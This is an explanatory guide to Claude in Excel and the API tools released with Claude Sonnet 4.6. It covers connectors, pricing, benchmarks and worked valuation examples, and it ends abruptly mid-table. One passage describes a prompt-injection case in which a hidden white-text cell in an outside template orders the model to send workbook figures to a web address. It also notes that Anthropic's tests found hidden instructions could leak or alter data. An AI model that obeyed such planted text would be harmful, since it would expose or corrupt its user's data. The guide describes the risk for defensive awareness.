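# Claude in Excel and the API tools released with Claude Sonnet 4.6

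## What Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, which also runs a chat assistant of the same name. In size and price, Sonnet models are between the larger, more expensive Opus models and the smaller, cheaper Haiku models. On 17 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed two products that run on its models. One is Claude in Excel, an add-in that puts Claude in a side panel of Microsoft Excel. (Anthropic launched it as Claude for Excel and now uses that name again.) The other is the API, through which developers' programs send requests to Claude.

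Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 available on every Claude plan, through the API and on the major cloud platforms, and set it as the default for Free and Pro users. It said the model could do work, including office tasks, that had previously needed an Opus model, at a Sonnet price. Its preference figures came from early testers using Claude Code, its coding tool, who preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time and to the larger Opus 4.5 59% of the time. Preferences about code are weak evidence about spreadsheets. Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6, released twelve days earlier, for problems where getting the answer exactly right matters most.

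### The basic terms, followed through one task

An analyst might keep a workbook that forecasts a retailer's revenue. When the retailer publishes its quarterly results, the analyst wants to add the new revenue figure to the workbook and put other analysts' estimates next to the forecast for the coming year.

Claude processes text as tokens, which are often only part of a word, and Anthropic bills API users by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) equates 100,000 characters with about 25,000 tokens, or four characters per token. A workbook with 100,000 characters of labels, formulas and values would therefore be about 25,000 tokens, though the ratio may well differ for a sheet full of long numbers.

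Claude's context window has to hold everything it takes into account at one time, including the analyst's question, the workbook's contents and the conversation so far. Sonnet 4.6 came with a window of one million tokens in beta, up from the standard 200,000. The analyst's workbook would take up a fortieth of the larger window. Web pages and company reports fill the space much faster, and irrelevant material can make the answer worse as well as more expensive.

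The retailer's new results are not in Claude's training data, so Claude needs a tool, which is a function it can request. For example, a tool might look up analysts' estimates. Its definition contains its name, a description of what it does, and the inputs it needs, in this case a company and a year. Claude writes a request with those inputs, and software outside the model runs the lookup and adds the result to the context window. Claude then continues with that result. The definition also takes up tokens, even if Claude never uses the tool.

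The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and software, so a data provider does not have to build a separate link for every AI product. A connector is one such link, which users switch on in their Claude settings. The connector for LSEG, a financial data company, covers market prices and analysts' estimates, among other things. If an analyst's firm has access to LSEG, the analyst can ask for the estimates in ordinary English and Claude will send the query.

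A developer at the same firm could do all of this without Excel, by writing a program that sends the retailer's name and a list of tools to Claude through the API. The program could repeat the request for 200 other companies overnight. The analyst's add-in and the developer's program use the same model and the same idea of a tool.

Both also face prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that a model reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose the analyst opens a forecasting template from an outside supplier, and one cell, in white text on a white background, contains an order to send the workbook's figures to a web address. Claude reads that cell along with everything else and may mistake the order for the analyst's own. Anthropic reported in its help page *Use Claude in Excel* that its own tests had found edge cases in which hidden instructions could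 make the add-in leak or alter data, and it told customers to use the add-in only with spreadsheets they trust. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as much harder to hijack than Sonnet 4.5 and about level with Opus 4.6, but that doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

### What changed on 17 February

The table includes the additions to the free plan because Anthropic mentioned them in the Sonnet 4.6 announcement, although it had released them six days earlier.

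| Feature | Product | Status on 17 February 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude apps, Excel add-in, API | Released; one-million-token context window in beta | All Claude plans (paid plans in Excel); API developers |
| MCP connectors in Excel | Claude in Excel | New, in an add-in that was itself in beta | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans |
| Web search and web fetch that filter results with code | API | New; on by default in the new tool versions with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | API developers |
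| Code execution, memory, programmatic tool calling, tool search, tool use examples | API | Generally available, after a beta | API developers |
| Compaction | API | Beta | Developers using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| File creation, connectors, skills, compaction | Claude chat assistant | Available since 11 February | Free plan |

For Excel users, the main change in February was that Claude's connectors to data providers now worked inside the Excel panel. Anthropic named six providers as examples: S&P Global, LSEG, Daloopa, PitchBook, Moody's and FactSet. Most of these connectors already existed. *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, an Anthropic post from October 2025, announced connectors for LSEG and Moody's and noted that the company had added S&P Capital IQ, Daloopa and PitchBook that July. Previously, an analyst could get LSEG's estimates in the Claude chat and carry them over to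 the workbook. Now the analyst could use the same connection in Excel without setting it up again.

The biggest API changes were to the search tools. Web search finds pages, and web fetch retrieves the full text of a page or PDF. In the new versions, Claude writes code that discards irrelevant content before it enters the context window, a technique Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. If a developer's program needs one revenue figure from a long results announcement, Claude can discard the rest. Anthropic also stopped charging for code execution when a request uses it with web search or web fetch.

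The five features that left beta do different jobs. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes each in a line, and the developer's overnight run shows how they can be used. Code execution gives Claude an isolated container in which to run code, so it can calculate a growth rate rather than guess it. With programmatic tool calling, Claude can write one script that looks up the estimates for all 200 companies and passes on only those that differ sharply from the firm's forecasts. Tool search lets Claude find the right tool in a large collection without loading every definition first. Memory is a directory of files that persists between conversations, where Claude might note that the retailer's financial year ends in January. Tool use examples are sample calls that a developer adds to a tool's definition, for instance to show that the lookup expects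 a four-digit year.

After the features left beta, developers no longer had to put a special beta header on each request to use them. The larger effect was commercial, since cautious companies could build on the features with less fear of sudden changes. Code execution had been in beta since May 2025 and memory since September, while programmatic tool calling and tool search had been in beta for less than three months. Web fetch also dropped its beta header on the same day, bringing the total to six features.

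Compaction, which automatically summarises the older part of a conversation to free space in the context window, remained in beta. Anthropic introduced it in the chat assistant in November 2025, in the Excel add-in in January 2026, and on the API with Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Sonnet 4.6 gained it on 17 February. On the API, a summary replaces the older material once a conversation nears a threshold that the developer can set, according to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 announcement.

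Press coverage has confused the timing of the free-plan features most, by merging them with the Sonnet 4.6 release. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026) reported on 11 February, when free users were still on Sonnet 4.5, that they could now have Claude create Excel, PowerPoint, Word and PDF files, connect outside services, and use skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* gives the same date and adds that paying customers had been able to create files since September. MacRumors' *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Brings Improved Coding, Computer Use, and Office Tasks*, published on 17 February, presented the features as part of that day's release. Anthropic's wording made this mistake easy, because it listed the features together with the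 free plan's move to Sonnet 4.6, which was the only one of these changes that was new.

The free plan did not include the Excel add-in. A free user could ask the chat assistant for a new spreadsheet file and download it, but could not open Claude beside a workbook in Excel.

### The Excel add-in before Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic introduced the add-in on 27 October 2025, the date of the original report in The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude's improved Excel integration to all Pro subscribers* (2025). It was a research preview running on Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic would choose the first 1,000 users from a waitlist of Max, Team and Enterprise customers. It could already read, change and create workbooks, and users could jump from an explanation to the cells it described.

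The waitlist lasted four weeks. On 24 November, Anthropic opened the beta to everyone on those three plans and added support for pivot tables, charts and file uploads, according to its *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps. It released Opus 4.5 the same day and moved the add-in to that model.

Pro subscribers, who pay for the cheapest of the four plans, did not get Claude in Excel until January. The Tech Outlook's *Claude in Excel now available for Pro plans* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's post of 23 January, which also announced that users could drag in several files at once, that Claude would avoid overwriting existing cells, and that long sessions would compact automatically. The Decoder was wary of automatic compaction, noting that Claude Code users already knew it to raise the risk of errors.

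The add-in still lacked some everyday Excel functions at that point, including conditional formatting and data validation, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, *Claude in Excel*. That version also listed Opus 4.5 as the only model available.

Both gaps closed in February, on different days. The editing functions came on 5 February with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists them:

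- editing existing pivot tables and charts
- conditional formatting, which colours or marks cells according to a rule
- sorting and filtering
- data validation, such as a dropdown list that restricts what a cell will accept
- finance formatting, which in practice meant switching gridlines on or off and setting print areas

Anthropic also said the add-in plans better before it acts and makes multi-step changes in one pass. In the same post, it listed automatic compaction and multi-file drag-and-drop as improvements, though it had released both in January.

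On 17 February, with the release of Sonnet 4.6, the add-in gained the connectors and a choice between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but no new editing functions. Claude's ability to fetch LSEG's estimates for the analyst without leaving the workbook came with this release, while its ability to highlight every quarter that fell short of the forecast came with Opus 4.6. The two releases' features are easy to confuse because Anthropic listed them under one "What's new?" heading on its help page. The same heading included a promotion that doubled usage limits in Excel "through March 19, 2025", evidently a misprint for 2026.

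After both updates, Claude still could not work with Excel's data tables, which recalculate a model across a range of inputs, or with macros and VBA, the language they are written in. The add-in was still in beta, and Anthropic advised against using it for client deliverables without human review or for audit-critical calculations without verification. Anthropic has since made it generally available on the same four paid plans.

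### What Sonnet 4.6 cost

Anthropic charged API users $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.6, the same as for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, so Sonnet 4.6 was 40% cheaper per token. If the developer's program sends Claude the 25,000-token workbook and gets back a 500-token answer, the input costs 7.5 cents and the output 0.75 cents. Input accounts for nearly all of the bill, which is why so many of the API changes aim to keep material out of the context window.

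Use of the Excel add-in counts towards the usage limits of the analyst's existing Claude subscription and is not billed per token, so a large workbook uses up the allowance faster.

Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and followed that with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Anthropic's reference page for the model, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, now lists it as "legacy", with retirement no sooner than 17 February 2027.

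## Reading, navigating and editing a workbook with Claude

Claude can work on a spreadsheet in two ways. In the Excel add-in, it calls functions that read or change cells. With computer use, it operates the software as a person would, by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and then looking at another screenshot to see what happened. If an analyst asks how the workbook arrives at next year's revenue, Claude in the add-in can fetch the relevant cells directly. With computer use, it would have to find the right tab, scroll to the row and click the cell to see the formula, because Excel normally displays only the result.

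In the computer use section of the Sonnet 4.6 announcement, Anthropic wrote that early users were seeing "human-level capability" in tasks like navigating a complex spreadsheet. This claim is about computer use, though it could be mistaken for a description of the Excel add-in. In the same passage, Anthropic conceded that the model still lagged behind the most skilled humans.

### What the computer-use scores measure

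Anthropic's main evidence on computer use came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model tries to carry out an instruction on a simulated computer running real software. The office software is LibreOffice, so the spreadsheet tasks do not involve Excel. A program checks the computer's final state and marks each task as passed or failed.

OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld from July 2025. It has 369 tasks, or 361 without those that need manual Google Drive setup, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. The benchmark's maintainers also run models under consistent settings, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists their results. The table shows these alongside Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, a larger model from June 2026, is taken from a comparison by R&D World (2026).

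| Model | Anthropic's figure | Maintainers' run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% (October 2025) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 72.1% (March 2026) |
| Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | not listed |
| Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% (August 2026) |

Sonnet 4.6 is a real improvement over Sonnet 4.5 on either count, solving 33 to 40 more of the 361 tasks. The 0.2-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 is less than one task, so it's best to treat them as tied.

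gentic.news, an AI news site, gives a human baseline of 72.4%, which would put Sonnet 4.6 level with people. However, a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, built a harder benchmark of 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts to emails and bank records, and reacting to a new email that arrives halfway through. Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of these tasks, though it earned 41.5% of the available partial credit.

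XLANG Lab also found that Sonnet 4.6 typically failed by being imprecise rather than by breaking down completely. This is a problem in spreadsheets because errors in a nearly correct workbook are harder to notice than a sheet full of error messages. The model spent only around 3% of its effort recovering from mistakes and another 3% repairing them.

Scores have risen a lot since then. By August 2026, the best system on OSWorld-Verified had reached 90.2%. Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* table, with 44.3% of tasks completed and 77.7% partial credit, but the table also lists a 31.4% result for the same model at the same effort setting, with no explanation for the difference. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, from a run in which Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but even the best of these systems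 left more than half of the long tasks unfinished.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% when it could only use the screen, mouse and keyboard, and 81.5% inside an agent system from the company Pointer that could also run code. Pointer may well have changed other things too, but the result fits the idea that a model does better when it can act on data directly rather than only by clicking. These scores don't measure the Excel add-in, which does no clicking.

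Computer use makes the most sense for software that Claude can't access any other way, such as an old accounting system without an API. In principle, it could also give Claude access to Excel features that the add-in lacks, because it lets Claude use any menu that a person can.

### How a request moves through the add-in

Suppose the analyst opens the retailer workbook and asks why forecast revenue falls in the fourth quarter. The side panel sends Claude the question, the conversation so far, a list of the tools it can use, and a short description of the workbook. Pluto Security, a company that sells security services for AI products, watched this traffic in 2026 and found that the description contained only sheet names and the number of rows and columns in each sheet. When its researchers asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23 with a confidential workbook open, the add-in sent no cell contents.

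To answer the analyst's question, Claude picks a sheet that looks relevant and calls get_range_as_csv, which returns a block of cells as comma-separated text. If the revenue formula refers to a sheet of store openings, Claude can fetch a range from that sheet next. It continues until it has enough information, then gives an answer with links to the cells it refers to. The analyst can click a link to check whether the formula there does what Claude described.

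This design keeps large workbooks from filling the context window, but Claude may answer without having read the whole file. Tab names like "Store openings" and "Revenue forecast" help Claude find the right sheet much more than "Sheet4" and "Sheet7 (old)" do. Naming the sheet and range also helps if the analyst knows where the answer should be.

Claude edits a workbook by calling a function that writes to it. If Claude changes an input, such as the number of new stores, Excel recalculates every formula that depends on it. Claude does not have to calculate the new revenue itself, and the result is as reliable as the workbook's formulas. This advantage is lost if Claude types a calculated number into a cell that should contain a formula.

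In February, Anthropic told users that Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments. The Microsoft Marketplace listing still advertises that Claude tracks every cell it changes, but Anthropic's current documentation for the add-in does not mention highlighting. Users can check with a small test edit before they rely on the highlighting.

### Sheets with thousands of rows

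Fetching ranges works well for a forecast with a few hundred cells, but less well for raw data. If the retailer's workbook has a row for each store's weekly sales, 100 stores over 100 weeks take up 10,000 rows. At 60 characters a row and four characters per token, reading them all would take about 150,000 tokens, or three quarters of a standard context window.

Claude can write code to handle this. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the Excel add-in as an example of programmatic tool calling. For the sales data, a script could fetch the rows in blocks, add up revenue by store and quarter, and return only a few hundred totals to Claude. A script can also make changes, such as converting 10,000 dates to one format.

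The drawback is that Claude never sees most of the rows. If one store reported its sales in thousands and the script didn't check for that, the totals would be wrong and the output might show no sign of the error. Anthropic advised developers that the technique is less useful when Claude should see and reason about all the intermediate results. Asking Claude to report the row count, any blanks, and the largest and smallest values along with the totals can help reveal such errors. For totals that will stay in the workbook, the analyst can ask for formulas that refer to the data, so that the totals update when someone adds a week.

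### Installing the add-in and using Excel's own features

An individual user opens the Claude listing on Microsoft's marketplace, selects "Get it now", starts the add-in from Excel's Add-ins menu, and signs in with a paid Claude account. The keyboard shortcut for opening the panel is Control+Option+C on a Mac and Control+Alt+C on Windows.

A company's administrator can use the Microsoft 365 Admin Center to deploy the add-in to everyone or to chosen groups. If the company has blocked the Office Store, the administrator has to upload a configuration file from Anthropic. Because of a known Microsoft bug, deployment fails for administrators who activate their role temporarily through Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, so they need a permanently active role. Firms that get Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry can use the add-in without individual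 Claude accounts.

In February, users could choose between two models. Anthropic now offers the models it thinks work best for office tasks, and an employer can shorten the list further.

Users can ask for Excel's own features in ordinary language. These are the main ones, with the kind of request that each suits:

- **Pivot tables**, which summarise rows by category: "Show revenue by region instead of by store." Claude can sort and filter an existing pivot table or change which fields it uses.
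- **Charts:** "Start the vertical axis at zero and move the legend to the bottom."
- **Data validation:** "Add a dropdown to the status column with Open, Delayed and Closed."
- **Conditional formatting:** "Mark every quarter that is below forecast in red."

Each request produces an ordinary Excel object that a colleague without Claude can keep editing. A red mark from conditional formatting also disappears when the quarter's figure recovers, whereas a cell that Claude had coloured red directly would stay red.

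### Keeping track of a long session

Claude warns the user before it overwrites existing data. The warning helps if Claude is about to paste a table over last year's figures, but not much if it is putting the wrong value in the correct cell, because the user has asked for a change there and will probably approve it. It is safer to save a copy of the workbook before a large edit, which also lets the user compare the two versions afterwards.

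In February, the add-in also had an optional log. If users turned it on in the settings or asked for it, Claude would add a sheet called "Claude Log" and record its actions there after each turn. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* still described the log in June 2026, but the company has since left it out of its documentation. Users can presumably still ask for such a sheet, since it contains only text. They can use the log to decide where to look for changes, but it isn't independent proof of what changed because Claude writes it. Anyone who receives the file also receives the log, unless somebody deletes it first.

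When a conversation gets long, the add-in compacts it into a new one. This can lose something the user said earlier, such as "don't touch the 2024 column", but it does not alter the workbook, and Claude can reread the cells whenever it needs them. Since February, Anthropic has added an Instructions field to the panel, which is a better place for standing rules because it applies to every conversation in Excel. If a rule matters only to the current task, it is simplest for the user to repeat it before the next big edit.

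### A worked example: increasing growth by 2%

One of Anthropic's sample prompts from February, "Increase growth rate by 2% and show the impact on terminal value", is realistic but has two very different answers.

Terminal value is what all of a company's cash flows after the end of a forecast are worth at that point. The usual shortcut assumes that cash flow will grow at a constant rate for ever. If the last forecast cash flow is C, the growth rate is g and the discount rate is r, each later year's cash flow is larger by a factor of 1 + g, but its value shrinks by a factor of 1 + r for every year of waiting. Adding up the endless series gives:

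Terminal value = C × (1 + g) / (r − g)

The formula only works if the growth rate, g, is smaller than the discount rate, r. Suppose the workbook has a cash flow of 100 in cell B1, a discount rate of 8% in B2 and a growth rate of 2% in B3. Cell B4 contains =B1*(1+B3)/(B2-B3), which evaluates to 102 / 0.06, or 1,700.

"Increase by 2%" can mean adding two percentage points, which takes a 2% growth rate to 4%, or making the rate 2% larger, which takes it to 2.04%.

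| Reading of the request | Growth rate | Calculation | Terminal value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 102 / 0.06 | 1,700 | |
| Two percentage points more | 4% | 104 / 0.04 | 2,600 | +53% |
| 2% of the old rate more | 2.04% | 102.04 / 0.0596 | about 1,712 | +0.7% |

Most finance people would mean 4%, and Claude may well assume the same. But a misunderstanding would cause a large error, because the value depends on the small difference between r and g. Going from 2% to 3% growth adds 360 to the value, and going from 3% to 4% adds another 540. The wrong reading is also easy to miss in the growth cell, since Excel displays 2.04% as 2% if the cell's format has no decimal places.

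A larger model adds another ambiguity. It often has one growth rate for the forecast years and a separate one for the years after them, and "growth rate" could refer to either. A safer request gives the cell, the old value and the new value:

> On the Valuation sheet, change the terminal growth rate in B3 from 2% to 4%. Do not change any other input or formula. Then give me the terminal value before and after, and list every cell you edited.

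Including the old value lets Claude notice if B3 does not contain 2%, which would mean the analyst has the wrong cell or an old version of the file.

Anthropic has since reworded its example, which now asks Claude to "flex the growth rate from 5% to 10%" and show the effect on terminal value. This makes the new rate clear, but the example just before it sets the discount rate to 8%. If someone tried both on this small workbook, the growth rate would exceed the discount rate and the terminal value would be −5,500. Excel would not report an error, because it allows division by a negative number.

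After the edit, the analyst can check it in a minute or two:

1. Click on B3 and read the formula bar, which shows the rate without the cell's rounding. It should be 4%.
2. Click on B4 and make sure it still contains the formula. If Claude has typed in 2,600 as a number, the cell looks right today but will not react to the next change.
3. Work out 104 / 0.04 separately. If the sheet shows 2,550, the growth rate has changed in the bottom half of the formula but someone has fixed the top half at 102.
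4. Set B3 back to 2%. The value should return to 1,700, and if it doesn't, something else in the workbook has changed.

In a real valuation, the terminal value also feeds into the company's total value, so the analyst should trace the change to that figure too. Comparing the workbook with the saved copy is the best way to find edits that Claude did not list.

### What the add-in still cannot do

Data tables, macros and VBA have been on Anthropic's list of missing features since October 2025, and they were still there in December 2026.

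| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data tables | Not supported | Not supported |
| Macros and VBA | Not supported | Not supported |
| Excel versions that Anthropic rules out | None listed | Excel 2016 and 2019 with a one-off or volume licence; iPad; Android; older Microsoft 365 builds |
| Files Claude can reach | The open workbook | Open Excel, PowerPoint and Word files, and the email or event open in Outlook |
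| Chat history | Lost at the end of a session | Kept on the user's device |

Macros are small programs stored in a workbook, and many finance teams use them to import data or produce monthly reports. The add-in accepts .xlsm files, the Excel format that can contain macros, so Claude can work with their cells. But a person has to run the macro and then ask Claude to read the sheet again.

The lack of data tables matters more for valuation work, where analysts use them to show a result under many combinations of assumptions. Anthropic's sample prompts even include a request for a "sensitivity table", which many analysts would build with exactly this feature. For the terminal value above, Claude can avoid the problem by writing an ordinary formula in each cell of a grid. With growth rates in B7 to E7 and discount rates in A8 to A10, the formula in B8 would be =$B$1*(1+B$7)/($A8-B$7), and Claude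 could copy it to the rest:

| Discount rate | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,683 | 2,040 | 2,575 | 3,467 |
| 8% | 1,443 | 1,700 | 2,060 | 2,600 |
| 9% | 1,263 | 1,457 | 1,717 | 2,080 |

This works because terminal value comes from a single short formula. A company's full valuation may be calculated across hundreds of cells, which Claude cannot easily condense into a formula for each cell of a grid. Claude could change the inputs one pair at a time and record the results, but these would be fixed numbers that go out of date as soon as anyone changes the model. For a full valuation, the analyst is better off creating the data table by hand.

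Anthropic has also stopped listing Excel for iPad as supported, because it lacks SharedRuntime, a component the add-in needs. In June, Anthropic listed it as supported from version 2.51. The add-in runs in Excel on the web, in sufficiently recent versions on the Mac, and on Windows with a Microsoft 365 subscription.

According to Anthropic's *Work across M365 apps*, Claude can now read and edit files that are already open with the add-in running, but it cannot create, open, close or switch files itself. An analyst who wants to copy figures from last quarter's workbook into a current one must open both files first. The cross-file setting is on by default for Pro and Max users and off for Team and Enterprise users, and each person has to switch it on separately in every application and on every device.

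Chat history is now saved when the user closes Excel, and the panel reopens the latest conversation for a workbook. The history is not available on other computers. Some Windows users also lost their history and uploaded skills after Microsoft's updates in September and October 2026, and Anthropic and Microsoft were still working on the problem. Anything a colleague will need later, such as the reason for a 4% growth rate, therefore belongs in the workbook.

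## Bringing financial data into Excel through connectors

Other analysts' estimates for the retailer aren't in the workbook, so Claude has to fetch them through a connector such as LSEG's.

### How a connector request works

Suppose the analyst wants the consensus forecast for the retailer's revenue, which is the average of what other analysts expect.

1. On a company plan, an owner of the Claude account first adds the LSEG connector for the organisation. The analyst then opens the connector settings in Claude, selects LSEG and logs in.
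2. The add-in downloads the analyst's list of connectors from Anthropic. The analyst can see the list by clicking the + button below the chat box and choosing "Connectors", as Anthropic's *Connectors and Skills* explains.
3. The analyst asks for the forecast. Claude chooses one of LSEG's tools and writes a request with the company and the year.
4. The request goes to a proxy, which is a relay server that Anthropic runs, and from there to LSEG. LSEG checks what the analyst's licence covers and returns the data.
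5. The figure enters Claude's context window, and Claude writes it into a cell as it would any other edit.

Pluto Security traced the connectors' route through a proxy at mcp-proxy.anthropic.com. Anthropic's *Use Claude for M365 with third-party platforms* says a firm's network has to allow that address. If connectors fail while the rest of the add-in works, a blocked address is a likely cause.

Claude may need several tool calls to answer one question. To find a company's credit rating, Claude first uses a Moody's tool called findEntity to get the company's ID, then passes that ID to getEntityRatings. If the first call returns the wrong ID, Claude gets a correct rating for the wrong company. Anthropic's *Using Moody's for financial analysis* therefore suggests writing "Apple Inc. (AAPL)" rather than just "Apple".

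Claude may also say that it can't get outside data when it can. Pluto Security found that the add-in's standing instructions included a statement that Claude could not connect to live data feeds, while the same request included the user's connectors as tools. In a test with a calendar connector in PowerPoint, Claude used the connector after one follow-up question. An analyst who gets a refusal can name the connector and ask again.

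Some providers add their own controls. By default, users have to approve each call to PitchBook, a database of private companies and deals, though PitchBook's *Help* pages explain how to change this to "Always allow". PitchBook also limits each user to 150 calls an hour and 300 a day. At three calls per company, a list of 100 acquisition targets would use up the daily allowance.

### What the six providers supply

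A Claude subscription doesn't include any of the providers' licensed data. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Financial Services* tells customers that they need valid licences with the providers they want to use, and an existing licence may not be enough.

S&P Global supplies its data through its AI subsidiary, Kensho, which asks customers to enquire about trials and pricing (Kensho, *Overview*). S&P Global's ChatGPT app uses the same Kensho service, and the company tells users that access is separate from their login for Capital IQ, its main research platform (S&P Global, 2026). FactSet clients have to confirm that their contract covers MCP access, according to Unique AI's *FactSet MCP Server Connection Guide*.

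Morningstar, PitchBook's parent company, said in *How are PitchBook Model Context Protocol (MCP) Connectors monetized today* (2026) that subscribers currently pay nothing extra for the PitchBook connector, but that it could charge separately later. The connector leaves out some of PitchBook's own analysis, including its valuation estimates, which stay on the PitchBook platform.

The table combines these terms with the data lists in Kensho's *Financial intelligence that speaks your language*, LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI*, Anthropic's *Moody's Credit MCP* and the announcements by Daloopa, PitchBook and FactSet (2025).

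| Provider | Main data | Separate subscription? | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Company financials, consensus estimates, market data, earnings-call transcripts, mergers and acquisitions | Yes, arranged with S&P or Kensho | Links to the original filing in Capital IQ Pro, where available |
| LSEG | Company financials, estimates, bond analytics, economic data, Reuters News | Yes, an LSEG licence | LSEG's licensed data, with a promise of "provenance and lineage" |
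| Daloopa | Reported financials and operating metrics for over 6,000 tickers | Yes, arranged with Daloopa | Link from each figure to its source document |
| PitchBook | Private companies, deals, investors, funds, research | Yes, a seat-based, unlimited or trial licence | PitchBook's own database and research |
| Moody's | Credit ratings and research, default risk, ownership, company financials | Yes; the subscription determines what Claude can see | Moody's own ratings and research, plus company filings and news |
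| FactSet | Company financials, consensus estimates, prices, ownership, mergers and acquisitions, supply chains | Yes, with MCP access in the contract | Standardised company filings and FactSet's other datasets |

Daloopa makes the most specific promise about sources. Anthropic's *Using Daloopa for Financial Analysis* describes a hyperlink from every value to its exact location in a filing or investor document, so an analyst can check a revenue figure in seconds. The data updates after companies report results, so it is unsuitable for intraday prices.

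LSEG's connector covers less than Anthropic described. In October 2025, Anthropic listed equities among the connector's live market data, but LSEG still lists historical share prices as a planned addition. The analyst can get estimates for the retailer from LSEG but may need another provider for the retailer's share price history. The analyst can then easily end up with figures from two providers in one model.

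### Connector data arrives as fixed values

If Claude writes an LSEG consensus revenue forecast of 4,200 into a cell, the cell contains only that number and has no connection to LSEG. If analysts cut their forecasts the next day, the cell will stay the same until someone asks Claude to fetch the figure again. The "real-time" data that Anthropic and the providers advertise can only mean data that is current when Claude requests it.

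Claude can also write formulas that fetch data. S&P Capital IQ, FactSet and LSEG Workspace have Excel plug-ins with such formulas. Lumonic, a data provider outside the six, advises its customers to ask Claude for refreshable Lumonic formulas "rather than static pasted values". Excel also has built-in functions that fetch data, such as STOCKHISTORY for share prices. In February, the add-in asked the user to confirm before it used STOCKHISTORY and similar functions.

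In these cases, the formula updates the number without using the connector. A formula from a provider's plug-in also needs that plug-in and a licence on each computer that refreshes it. The analyst can tell which kind of data a cell holds by clicking it, because the formula bar shows either a plain number or a function.

A valuation often needs fixed values. If an investment committee approved a price based on the figures for 30 September, those figures shouldn't change when somebody opens the file in November. Fixed values become a problem when they are undated and a colleague assumes they are current.

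### Four ways to get a figure into a model

| Method | Accuracy | Traceability | Refresh | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Good, if Claude requests the right company, period and measure | Best with Daloopa; varies by provider | Ask Claude again | Provider's licence and Claude usage |
| Uploaded filing | Best for what the company reported, if Claude reads the right line | Page in a document the analyst keeps | Upload the next filing | Claude usage, which is high for long documents |
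| Web search | Depends on the website | Link to a page that may change | Search again | Claude usage |
| Provider's Excel plug-in | Good, if the analyst enters the right formula | Formula shows the company, period and measure | Recalculates in the workbook | Provider's licence |

Kensho advertises "Same question, same answer, every time" for its service because no AI model takes part in the retrieval. This is an advantage over web search, but Claude must first turn the analyst's words into a query, and Kensho's claim doesn't cover that step. Claude could interpret "last year's earnings" as net income or EBITDA, for either the calendar year or the financial year. The plug-in uses much the same data, but lets the analyst read the query in the cell.

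An uploaded filing is the best evidence of what a company reported. One of Anthropic's February sample prompts was for Claude to fill in a valuation template from a 10-K, the annual report that US-listed companies file with the regulator. But a 400,000-character 10-K would take up about 100,000 tokens, or half of a standard context window, while a connector can return just the line the analyst needs. A filing also contains no consensus estimates.

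Connectors use tokens too. In Prince's *The hidden economics of AI agents*, LSEG's head of enterprise AI points out that the cost depends on the prompt, the tools the model considers, the calls it makes and the data that comes back. Asking for one measure and one period reduces the data returned.

The plug-in is the best choice for standard figures in a model that the firm updates every quarter, because nobody has to repeat the requests. A connector is more useful for one-off research, such as finding suitable peers and comparing their margins. Web search is useful for recent or unusual facts that the databases lack, such as a store closure announced this morning, but websites can be wrong or out of date. If two sources disagree about a reported figure, the analyst should check the filing.

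### Valuing a company from its peers

A common way to value a company is to see what investors pay for similar ones. The usual measure, called a multiple, is a peer's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash) divided by its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

Suppose the analyst picks four peers. All the numbers here are invented and in millions of dollars.

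| Peer | Enterprise value | EBITDA, past 12 months | Past multiple | EBITDA, next 12 months | Forecast multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 9.0 | 120 | 7.5 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 125 | 8.0 |
| C | 1,200 | 100 | 12.0 | 125 | 9.6 |
| D | 1,300 | 100 | 13.0 | 130 | 10.0 |
| Median | | | 11.0 | | 8.8 |

With four peers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the past multiples of 9, 10, 12 and 13 give 11. The company the analyst is valuing earned 50 over the past 12 months, which makes it worth 11 × 50, or 550.

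Now suppose the firm has Daloopa for reported results and LSEG for estimates, and analysts expect the company to earn 60 over the next 12 months. Both providers' figures may carry the label "EBITDA", and Claude could combine them in several ways:

| Peer multiples | Company's EBITDA | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
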